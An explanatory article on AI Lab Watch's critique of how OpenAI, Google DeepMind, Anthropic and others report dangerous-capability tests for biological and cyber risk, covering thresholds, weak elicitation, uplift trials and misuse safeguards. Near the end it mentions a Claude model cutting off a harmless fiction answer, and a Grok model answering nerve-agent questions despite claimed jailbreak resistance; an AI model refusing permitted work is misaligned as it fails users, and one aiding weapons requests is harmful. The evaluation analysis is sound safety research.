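# AI Lab Watch's critique of AI companies' dangerous-capability reports

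## What is AI Lab Watch, and how are capability tests meant to show that a model is safe?

AI Lab Watch is a website on which Zach Stein-Perlman, a writer on AI safety, tracked what the leading AI companies were doing to prevent catastrophes. This included their dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a new model could substantially help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Companies run these tests around the time of a release and publish the results, usually concluding that the model is safe to release. Stein-Perlman argued in 2025 that the published results mostly do not support that conclusion. A model could still be safe even if the company's published results do not show it.

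Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024 as a one-person project with no funding or affiliation (*Introducing AI Lab Watch*, 2024). Its core was a scorecard that listed things a company could do for safety and graded each company on the public evidence. Stein-Perlman rebuilt it from scratch in 2025, and in July of that year it graded seven companies in seven weighted categories. Risk assessment, which includes capability testing, had the largest weight, at 27% of the total. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 27%, followed by Google DeepMind at 21% and OpenAI at 17%. None of the other four scored above 5%. Stein-Perlman endorsed the words on the site more than the numbers, and described the scores and weights as largely judgment calls.

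In September 2024 Stein-Perlman published a post that collected good practices for dangerous-capability evaluations and compared the companies against them, but admitted to not having worked out which of the individual tests were good. A companion site about the companies' tests, AI Safety Claims Analysis, followed in spring 2025. In *I made a new safety scorecard* Stein-Perlman called it approximately the only analysis of its kind. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), published on 9 June 2025, is the main statement of the critique. It complains that companies rarely explain why strong-looking results indicate safety, and that their tests underestimate the models. In a comment on the post, Stein-Perlman was unsure how much this mattered, since test results might not change companies' decisions much in practice. According to a later copy of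 the site, its maintenance ended in September 2025.

### From a threshold to a release

AI Lab Watch criticizes capability reports, in which a company publishes its tests of a new model and its conclusions. Companies call these reports system cards or model cards. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), publishing these reports gives the public evidence for safety claims and lets outsiders check the methods.

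A capability report matters because of the company's safety policy. Twelve companies published such policies after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), and legislators have begun to base reporting rules on them. Stein-Perlman divides a policy into four parts: capability thresholds beyond which a model might be dangerous by default, a way of testing for them, a planned response, and some form of accountability. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for catastrophic risks, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that in response companies usually promise both to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) against theft and to put safeguards on the model in use. Anthropic grades these protections in AI Safety Levels (ASLs). As of September 2025, its most powerful model, Claude Opus 4.1, required ASL-3 safeguards,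 according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025). ASL-3 is the level for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

A finding of "below the threshold" therefore lets the company release the model without the stronger safeguards. OpenAI's version in 2024 had four risk levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, and the company could deploy a model only if it rated Medium or lower once safety measures were in place. These policies are largely voluntary commitments that companies can rewrite. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a finding by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, that the largest companies had weakened key commitments.

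A company can also defend a release by arguing that its safeguards work, whatever the model can do. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes both options and notes that, until recently, companies relied on the claim that their models lacked the dangerous abilities. The evidence for that claim has to come entirely from capability tests.

### Ruling a danger out

What matters is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with ordinary resources such as internet search. Researchers can measure it by giving some participants the model and others only the internet. Such experiments are slow and expensive, and nobody can responsibly let participants go as far as building a working weapon. Companies therefore rely on substitutes, often sets of exam questions.

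A test can still rule out a dangerous capability if it is clearly easier than the real harmful task and the model clearly fails it. Any model able to do the real task would have passed the test, so a model that fails cannot do the real task. Stein-Perlman's September 2024 post uses the same reasoning to advise companies that an easier test is fine, because a model will pass it before it becomes able to do the harder task.

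Failing a dangerous-capability test is strong evidence that a model is safe, but passing one is only weak evidence that it is dangerous. Similarly, someone who fails the written part of a driving test is not ready to drive, but many people who pass it still can't drive safely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, and that 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones would pass a certain test. A fail cuts the chance of danger to a little over 1%, while a pass raises it only to 15%. A pass therefore doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but it does mean the company needs a different argument that the model is safe.

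The usual standard for deciding whether models "clearly fail" a test is an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same questions. Without it, a score of 69% is close to meaningless. Exams contain ambiguous questions and questions whose official answers are wrong, so on a hard exam 69% may be about as well as anybody does.

### How a test can understate a model

A model's failure on a test suggests that it lacks a dangerous capability only if testers have brought out its full ability. They try to do this through elicitation, which means prompting, tools, extra training and repeated attempts. Stein-Perlman lists ordinary ways elicitation can fail: testers withhold a crucial tool, or the model stops early or puts a right answer in the wrong format. Real-world users can fix all of these problems.

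METR ran into the problem in 2024 when it tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The model struggled to use tools in METR's basic software setup and did worse than public models. In a setup adapted to it, it performed about as well as the best public models, according to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (September 2024). METR judged that only a small share of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limits of the model, and it could not confidently set an upper bound on the model's abilities in the time it had.

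The number of attempts allowed also affects how capable a model looks. Under the scoring rule called pass@k, a task counts as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model with a 10% chance of solving each task on any one attempt scores 10% under pass@1. Under pass@10 it scores about 65%, because the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

A model that averages 10% on pass@1 can score at most 65% on pass@10. If it always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine, extra attempts add nothing and its pass@10 score is still 10%. A reader who sees only a published pass@1 score of 10% therefore cannot tell where between 10% and 65% the pass@10 score lies.

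Which rule is fair depends on whether a user could recognise a good attempt. OpenAI allowed 128 attempts on coding questions from its job interviews, because the candidate gets the checking programs with the question and can submit only an answer that passes. For repairs to real software, it counted single attempts, because a working engineer does not know in advance which checks the repair must pass. Anthropic once gave another reason for counting one success in ten as a pass, which Stein-Perlman endorses: a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily to succeed much more often. This reason seems right when the worry is what a model could soon be made to do, but less convincing when the worry is a novice who cannot tell a good protocol from a bad one.

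### The case of o1-preview

Luca Righetti, now a senior research fellow at the AI governance research institute GovAI, applied this logic to o1-preview in 2024. OpenAI had rated the model's biological risk Medium because it could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat. When biologists compared its answers with those of human experts, they preferred the model's for accuracy 72% of the time (this was a version without the final safety training). To be rated High, the model would have had to meaningfully help people with only basic training, such as an introductory biology course. OpenAI concluded that o1-preview fell short of this because creating a biological threat takes hands-on laboratory skills "that the models cannot replace."

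OpenAI was developing a laboratory study of that point with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but released the model without its results. Instead, OpenAI used three sets of multiple-choice questions as early indicators. For each set, Righetti asked whether the questions were clearly easier than coaching a novice in the laboratory, and whether o1-preview clearly failed them.

| Test | o1-preview | Experts | Clearly easier than coaching a novice? | Clear failure? |
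|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 81% | about 79%, with internet | Yes | No |
| Tacit knowledge | 69% (near-final version) | Not given | Plausibly, but outsiders could not see the questions | Unknown |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39% (near-final version) | 60%, with specialist software | No | Partly: below experts, above guessing |

The makers of ProtocolQA introduced errors into published laboratory procedures, and the model must pick the fix from a list of answers. Real troubleshooting offers no such list, so Righetti accepted that a clear failure would be solid evidence of safety. But the model did not fail. Near-final versions scored 73% and 75%, and the final version scored 81%. OpenAI did not mention that the test's makers had measured expert performance at about 79%.

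Righetti complained that OpenAI gave no expert score for the tacit-knowledge test, which covers details that people normally learn only by doing the work or knowing those who do. OpenAI supplied one that December in a second report, also titled *o1 System Card* (2024). The median expert scored 57%, and experts' consensus answers scored 80%. Every model OpenAI tested beat the median expert, but none beat the consensus. Righetti had suspected that 69% might already be an expert's score, and for a typical expert that was correct.

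OpenAI got its best result on Cloning Scenarios, which was also its least relevant test. The questions are puzzles about joining pieces of DNA over many steps, and each takes experts 10 to 60 minutes. FutureHouse, a research organisation, built the set to find out whether models could assist professional biologists. Some biological threats involve no cloning, and a model could fail these puzzles while still being a decent laboratory coach. The gap between 39% and 60% is real evidence of a limit, though not a firm one, because OpenAI used 33 questions, so 39% means thirteen right answers, and random guessing would yield about 20%.

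Righetti also doubted that the model's solo score was the right measure, since a novice could feed it the puzzle piece by piece. On an earlier set of long biology questions, novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with help from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o scored near zero by itself, though the company may have changed the questions or the marking in between. Righetti also objected that the experts on Cloning Scenarios had DNA software and o1-preview did not. This objection turned out weaker than it looks, because the US AI Safety Institute gave the model such tools and saw no clear effect on its cloning score. In any case, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report in *LABBench2* that later models have passed the human level on the original questions, though they note that the human scores had their own problems.

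None of the three tests met both conditions. Righetti concluded only that the published tests left it unclear, perhaps even to OpenAI, whether o1-preview belonged in the High category, not that the model was dangerous. Some later evidence favours OpenAI. For the December report, the company rewrote the ProtocolQA questions so that the model had to supply the answer itself, and tested 19 scientists with PhDs for comparison. The median scientist scored 42%, and all the models, including o1-preview, scored lower. This is a better rule-out test than the original, but it doesn't show how far below an expert a model must be before it is no use to a beginner.

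Righetti credited OpenAI for publishing its scores and describing its tests, without which this analysis would not have been possible. Other companies disclosed much less about their methods, which made their safety claims harder to check. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which Righetti co-wrote, later proposed a standard for what such reports should disclose.

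## Where, according to Stein-Perlman, do the reports fail to support their conclusions?

Righetti's analysis covered one report on one model. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman asked similar questions about the latest reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies that published the most. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but shared no results. Amazon did a small amount of testing on its Nova models and also shared no results.

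Stein-Perlman makes three complaints. The companies rarely explain how they conclude from test scores that a model is safe. They elicit the models' capabilities poorly, so the scores are too low. And no outside mechanism holds them accountable for running the tests well or interpreting the results sensibly. Most of the post concerns the missing explanations, and the biology tests show that problem most clearly.

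### OpenAI and Google DeepMind on biology

According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, o3 fell short of the High threshold for biological risk, though OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI never explained how it concluded that o3 was just below the threshold, or what result would have put it above. OpenAI published four biology tests. It described one, a set of long questions about creating a biological threat, as close to saturation, the point at which a test can no longer rule out a capability. Stein-Perlman says o3 matched or substantially beat the experts on the other three.

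This is mostly right, but it depends on which experts the models are compared with. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, every OpenAI model beat the human average of 40%, including the much older GPT-4o. On the tacit-knowledge test, o3 beat the 80th-percentile score among experts with PhDs (63%), but not the experts' consensus score of 80%. On the open-answer version of ProtocolQA, only one version of o3 reached the median expert's score of 42%, and none reached the consensus score of 54%.

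The version that did reach 42% had internet access and had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. That version is the relevant one for judging what a model could do if misused, so ProtocolQA doesn't clearly show the model failing either. OpenAI could have argued, but didn't, that a model is safe until it beats a consensus of experts, which o3 failed to do on two tests.

OpenAI had already used the same "on the cusp" sentence about deep research, a model that browses the web to answer complicated questions. According to OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, that model scored at most 28% on the same ProtocolQA questions. The best score later rose to at least 42%, but OpenAI's description of the risk stayed the same. Both models may have been just below the threshold, but OpenAI gave readers no way to tell how close they were.

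Google DeepMind gave less explanation for its conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous CBRN capabilities. It said the model did not "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key bottleneck stages. This could be a good argument, since a novice who gets stuck at one essential step never gets a weapon. But the evidence for it would have to come from open-ended red-teaming, in which testers probe a model freely. DeepMind mentioned such red-teaming but, Stein-Perlman reports, published only the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. Readers cannot tell whether DeepMind believed that the model was weaker than an expert, or that it would be safe even if it were stronger.

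### Why Anthropic cleared one Claude model and not the other

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 together in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. It judged that Sonnet 4 did not need them and released it under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. Stein-Perlman objects that, in the case of Sonnet 4, Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests the decision depended on.

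| Biology test | Anthropic's threshold | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable; 5× or more a significant added risk | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules danger out; above 80% rules it in | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
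| Four LAB-Bench tasks | Human level on all four | Near human level | Human level or better on three |

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 got the same score on the knowledge questions, and both beat the experts on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, so neither test can explain why Anthropic treated them differently. They differed in the uplift trial, the long virology tasks and the red-teaming. Red-teamers from the consultancy Deloitte found Sonnet 4 similar to the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4.

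Sonnet 4 scored between 50% and 80% on both long virology tasks, a range that calls for further evaluation under Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic reported that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold". This is true, but to clear a model the company needs a score below the *rule-out* threshold. The other tests may have served as the further evaluation, though Anthropic doesn't say so.

Anthropic also pointed out repeatedly that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman replies that this doesn't mean Sonnet 4 lacks dangerous capabilities. The comparison with Sonnet 3.7 is more useful, because Anthropic had already judged that model safe under ASL-2, but it depends on that judgment being right. In its Sonnet 3.7 report, Anthropic called its test from LAB-Bench (the collection that includes ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios) saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger.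 The Claude 4 report included the test again, with a threshold, but didn't repeat the warning.

Stein-Perlman calls two of the thresholds "absurd" and leaves the reasons to the companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis. One is the threshold for the knowledge questions, which requires a model to beat experts on 27 of 33. A model exactly as good as the experts would beat them on roughly half of the questions, and both Claude models beat them on 17. To reach 27, a model would have to be much better than the experts. But the policy is about helping people with basic technical training, and a model only as good as an expert could presumably help them a lot. Anthropic added that the scores on this test were unreliable because humans had graded the answers.

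### The uplift trial

The other threshold is for the uplift trial, the test that comes closest to measuring how much a model would help someone cause harm. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies, only Anthropic had reported one with human participants.

Anthropic gave groups of 8–10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte marked the plans against a list of key steps. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Dividing by the control group's score gives an uplift of 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. In its threat analysis, Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at 5× and treated any uplift up to 2.8× as acceptable.

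Stein-Perlman probably calls this absurd because the control group scored 25%, so a 5× uplift would require a score of 125%. Even if the model helped every participant write a perfect plan, the uplift would be only 4×. Anthropic offered an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it is also impossible to reach, because it would require a score of 105%.

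The 5× figure probably made sense in its original setting, the real world, where a novice's chance of building a bioweapon starts close to zero and could easily grow fivefold. But a score that starts at 25% can't grow fivefold, because it stops at 100%. Anthropic said that written plans are a much weaker proxy for the real thing and that it kept a similar threshold "to be conservative", but a threshold is not conservative if no plan can reach it.

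However, the unreachable threshold seems to have done little harm in this case. The lower threshold of 2.8× is reachable, since it corresponds to a score of 70%. Opus 4 fell below it, so on a literal reading its result was acceptable, but Anthropic decided the result was too close to the threshold to rule out ASL-3. Sonnet 4 was much further below it. Anthropic did not explain why the risk would be acceptable if a model raised people's scores from 25% to, say, 69%.

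The evidence that Sonnet 4 fell well short is also weaker than it looks. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the model that was "likely less capable" than the one it released, though it did not expect further testing to change its decision. The groups were small, and Anthropic gave the control group's average as 25% ± 13%. If the ±13% is the uncertainty in the average, the true average could be as low as 12%, which would put Sonnet 4's result at 3.5 times the control group's. If it is the spread between participants, the average is much more reliable. In Anthropic's favour, every participant made at least one critical error, even those who used Opus 4.

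### Cyberattacks

The companies' cyber conclusions are better supported. OpenAI tests hacking skills with Capture the Flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string of text. Stein-Perlman notes that deep research solved 70% of the professional-level challenges and that OpenAI never said what score would indicate danger.

The post adds that the model did this without the internet, but the main results in OpenAI's report give 70% for the released model with web access and 47% without it. Stein-Perlman may have meant another version, which OpenAI tested without the final safety measures and with settings adjusted to improve its offline results. Web access matters because the model often found published solutions online. On single attempts, its professional-level score with web access was about 30%, which fell to 18% once OpenAI removed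 the attempts that had found such help. The complaint about the missing threshold still holds, though. The later o3 solved 59% of professional challenges without web access, given 12 attempts at each, and OpenAI said only that it did not "sufficiently succeed".

OpenAI argued more convincingly that Capture the Flag challenges leave out much of what makes real attacks hard. The solver knows that a weakness exists, gets a hint about where to start and doesn't have to avoid detection. So OpenAI also built two simulated networks, one of them deliberately easy, and tested whether o3 could carry out a whole attack. o3 failed on both, even with a rough plan, and succeeded only when OpenAI supplied part of the solution as code. This is much closer to a proper rule-out test than anything in OpenAI's biology results. An outside firm, Pattern Labs, found that o3 solved none of its four hard challenges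 and would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

Anthropic named two kinds of network test as its key indicators of catastrophic cyber risk. Opus 4 solved two of the four challenges of the simpler kind, while Sonnet 3.7 had solved none. The more realistic kind used three simulated networks of 25–50 machines each, and Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 achieved "generally higher performance" than Sonnet 3.7 on all three. Since Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them, Stein-Perlman infers that Opus 4 must have done very well. Anthropic did not run this test on Sonnet 4. Its policy set no formal cyber threshold for either model to stay below.

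Stein-Perlman criticizes Google DeepMind less here, accepting that its cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety. But DeepMind didn't say what score would have changed its conclusion.

### How much better could the models have done?

Stein-Perlman's main example of weak elicitation is RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. On part of it, Anthropic scored 0.21 with Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 with the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already scored 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6. The 0.30 gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 is ten times the 0.03 gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

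Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes this is because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but he acknowledges there might be a good reason and asks Anthropic to explain. Some of the gap could come from different time limits or ways of combining attempts, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much ability Anthropic missed.

In a clearer case, Meta concluded from low scores on some cyber tests that its model was not dangerous. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman notes that the model did lack dangerous cyber capabilities, but Meta's tests had given the company no good reason to think so.

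The number of attempts can matter just as much. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts instead of one, with no change to the model. Stein-Perlman criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for allowing only one attempt on such tasks, and points out that Anthropic had planned to use pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds.

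In Anthropic's test of repairs to real software, the scoring method could determine whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold. Anthropic set the threshold at solving more than half of 42 difficult problems, averaged over ten runs. Opus 4 solved 16.6 on average, so it stayed below. The average doesn't show whether Opus 4 solved 22 or more of the problems at least once across the ten runs, which would have put it over the threshold under pass@10.

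The charge is too broad, though. Anthropic reported the model's best run on several AI research tasks, including one in which Opus 4 made a piece of code 73 times faster. It also sometimes explained why it didn't count the best attempt. On a set of creative biology questions, Sonnet 4 averaged 0.37 but scored 0.74 when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker wouldn't know which answer was right.

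The Future of Life Institute compared what the companies disclosed about their methods. Anthropic allowed 30 attempts on its cyber challenges and five on one of the long virology tasks. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts on cyber challenges but often only one on AI research tasks. Google DeepMind mentioned neither repeated attempts nor tools. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* does specify single attempts, but for Google's ordinary performance benchmarks.

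Stein-Perlman doesn't mention another sign of trouble in Anthropic's report. On a set of internal AI research tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, below the older Sonnet 3.7's 0.440. Anthropic suggested this might be partly because it had tuned the prompts for the older model. All three scores were well below the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set in advance, so better prompts would have had to raise the new models' scores a great deal to change the conclusion.

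### Do the complaints stand on their own?

The complaint about missing explanations is the strongest, because it would hold even if the elicitation were perfect. Anyone can check it by looking for the reasoning that connects the scores to the conclusion. Anthropic is a partial exception, since it published some numerical thresholds and said it withheld others because they are sensitive. Sensitivity is a fair reason to withhold test questions and some results, but it is harder to see why it would prevent a company from explaining why 2.8× is acceptable.

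A commenter on the post, Noosphere89, defended Anthropic's very high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require a model to keep track of a long project or learn as it goes, so a model could beat experts on them and still be much less useful in practice. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly argues that existing tests are not strong evidence that language models can help amateurs develop bioweapons, largely because the tests provide so little information. The companies may well have been right about their models. But such tests can't establish safety either, and a company that relies on the weakness of its tests should say so. Even Noosphere89 agreed that Anthropic's lack of transparency about its reasoning was a problem.

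Weak elicitation matters most where the scores were low. In cyber and AI research, the case for safety depends on the models' failures, so poor elicitation could invalidate it. The criticism adds little in biology, where several models had already matched experts and higher scores would only make the missing explanation more important. Stein-Perlman calls the examples "cherry-picked" and says that public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. A handful of chosen cases can show that companies are able to underestimate a model badly, but not that they usually do, so the cases don't fully support the post's claim that reported capabilities are "substantially—sometimes massively" too low.

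Stein-Perlman spends only a few lines on the accountability complaint, and the companies did involve outsiders. Deloitte marked Anthropic's trial, Pattern Labs tested o3, and Anthropic shared its complete CBRN assessment with outside partners. Anthropic also had a separate internal team criticise its findings. But Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions there, and an internal advisory group made them at OpenAI. A company can reach a well-supported conclusion without an outside judge, so this complaint doesn't show that any particular report fails, though the lack of such a judge does explain why the other two complaints are so hard to settle from outside.

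### What Stein-Perlman asked for

Stein-Perlman wanted companies to publish their results, explain how they interpret them and say what would change their minds. According to the post, that "should be easy," while better elicitation and "hard accountability" would take more effort.

In a comment that opens with "So what?", Stein-Perlman doubted that test results change companies' decisions much. The usual argument for the tests is that a company learns about a risk and responds to it, but Stein-Perlman thought the companies' safety policies were weak or at least vague. The results might inform governments instead, though Stein-Perlman didn't "really see it". Stein-Perlman wrote the critique anyway because the companies were doing the tests poorly and misleading people about it, and although some experts knew this, nobody had written it up. Test results had already affected at least one company's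 decisions, however. Less than three weeks before the post, Anthropic had put stronger safeguards on Opus 4 because its tests could not rule out the danger.

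## How have the companies responded, and were their conclusions right?

No company appears to have answered *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* point by point. As of August 2026, none of the post's 13 comments was from anyone who identified as an AI company employee. One commenter, sanxiyn, agreed with the complaint about elicitation, saying that Claude Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown security flaws and that testers who couldn't get it to do so lacked skill.

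People at Anthropic did respond to individual complaints elsewhere. In an online discussion of the Claude 4 release, a commenter writing as a member of the company conceded that the uplift score behaves a bit oddly because it hits a ceiling, and added that Anthropic measures uplift in several ways. Stein-Perlman also mentioned a "reasonable" person at Anthropic who thought it fair to allow only one attempt on software repairs, but didn't give that person's argument.

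The companies changed their claims over the summer of 2025. Nothing indicates that the post was the reason, and Anthropic had changed its claims before the post was published.

### The companies' own case

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) gives the fullest account of a company's reasoning. Anthropic argued that a chatbot differs from a website because it can help someone through a problem as it happens, and may supply practical know-how that is hard to find elsewhere. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test to scoring comfortably above them, even though the experts were answering questions in their own specialities. Anthropic claimed only that its trial of written plans showed Claude could plausibly help a non-expert attacker, since such plans leave out hands-on skill,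 access to materials and persistence.

Anthropic had less evidence from real laboratories. In 2024 it ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It saw no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the internet-only group, and Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on know-how might be a smaller obstacle than many people think. The pilot was too small, and its procedures too basic, to provide stronger evidence.

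Anthropic called the topic "rife with uncertainty", including how capabilities "translate to risk", and disclosed that its own staff debate how large the risk is. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution about Opus 4: if nobody knows how scores translate into danger, and the harm could be enormous, it makes sense to add safeguards before anyone has proved the danger. But it also makes it harder to conclude that a model is safe, and Anthropic still didn't explain why Sonnet 4 didn't warrant the same concern.

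OpenAI relies more openly on overall judgement. Its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy it revised in April 2025, uses "indicative thresholds", which are scores that OpenAI chooses in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal advisory group weighs these scores alongside other evidence. This approach has some merit, because every available test is a loose proxy for the real danger, and a fixed pass mark on any one of them could force a decision that is too cautious or too lax. But OpenAI didn't publish the indicative thresholds for o3's biology tests.

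The companies' other defence is that full disclosure could help attackers. A set of biological weapons questions with marked answers would be a study guide. Detailed results would show an attacker which steps a model gets right and which of its answers to distrust. Even announcing that a model is dangerous might encourage someone to try it. This justifies keeping some material private, but if a company also withholds its reasoning, readers can't tell whether its evidence is sensitive or just poor. An independent expert could inspect the private material and vouch for it.

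### From "not capable" to "safeguarded"

In its May 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had been "sufficiently far below" the CBRN threshold, but expected later models to approach or cross it soon. It applied the safeguards to Opus 4 provisionally, and might remove or adjust them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and in August with GPT-5. Also in August, Google DeepMind did the same for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, as did xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for Grok 4, which it had released in July. All four companies now said that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists, though not states, create biological weapons, and that safeguards prevented this.

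The reversal doesn't prove that the spring reports were wrong. It mostly concerned newer and stronger models, and OpenAI had said in April that its models were "on the cusp" of the threshold, which fits what it said in July. The new claim is also much easier to support, because a company needs very little evidence to say that a model *might* be dangerous. It is harder for the company to show that its safeguards work.

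In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, published on 27 August 2025, Stein-Perlman examined the companies' safeguards against misuse. The main one is a classifier, a program that checks the model's output and blocks dangerous answers. Stein-Perlman also rated how well each company protected its model's weights, since a thief can easily switch the safeguards off. The ratings used a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs up to SL5, the level needed to keep out states. SL3 seemed appropriate for the models of the time, because criminals might steal one and let it spread.

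| Company | Safeguards against misuse | Security of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasonable plan, with decent evidence that it is fairly robust | Adequate if its claims are true, but with a dubious exception for insiders |
| OpenAI | Reasonable plan with decent evidence, though less than Anthropic's | Nothing substantive published; probably slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Almost no information | SL2, which is credible but too low |
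| xAI | Unspecified "filters"; dubious | Claim "very implausible" |

Anthropic claimed protection against organised criminals and corporate spies, but its standard made an exception for insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the weights. The exception probably covers many employees, and an outsider who hacks one of them gains the same access. Anthropic added the exception shortly before it had to meet the standard, and Stein-Perlman presumed it couldn't meet the standard without it.

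xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests, even when testers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. Stein-Perlman found that the model didn't refuse direct questions about making a nerve agent, though xAI may have kept its safeguards narrow on purpose. On the day xAI claimed that its security could stop criminals, news broke that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations.

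Some of these ratings are guesses, and Stein-Perlman labelled the one for OpenAI's security level as a guess. The verdict on Google DeepMind's misuse safeguards is firmer because anyone can check that the report contains almost no information. Stein-Perlman also thought misuse through the companies' own services was a relatively small problem that the companies largely knew how to solve, and treated their performance on it mainly as a warning about harder problems, such as protecting future models from theft by states. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all reserved the option to weaken their safeguards if competitors didn't adopt similar ones.

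Safeguards also block harmless work. In a comment on the August post, Kaj Sotala described Claude Opus cutting off an answer about a fictional galactic empire, apparently because the setting included genetically engineered characters. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% a year later to reduce false alarms, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology that could be used for good or harm.

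### The reports of 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was treating its strongest models as past CB-1, the lower of two thresholds. Its September report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, and Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the biology and cybersecurity safeguards make this possible. Mythos is less restricted, and organisations have to apply for it.

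Anthropic has been increasingly open about its doubts over CB-2. In June it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It held the September judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Later that month it also placed Claude Opus 5.5 between the two thresholds, and this time it gave a reason. It said Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and that these limited how well the model could replace scarce experts.

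The November report on Mythos 5.2 included more of the evidence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its account of an exercise in which scientists used the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in the other 14 of 16 did. If a working day is eight hours, the graders' estimate implies that the model made the work seven or eight times faster.

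The quality of the work was much less impressive. No submission had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers only loosely related to the problem and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and running analyses but poor at judging what matters.

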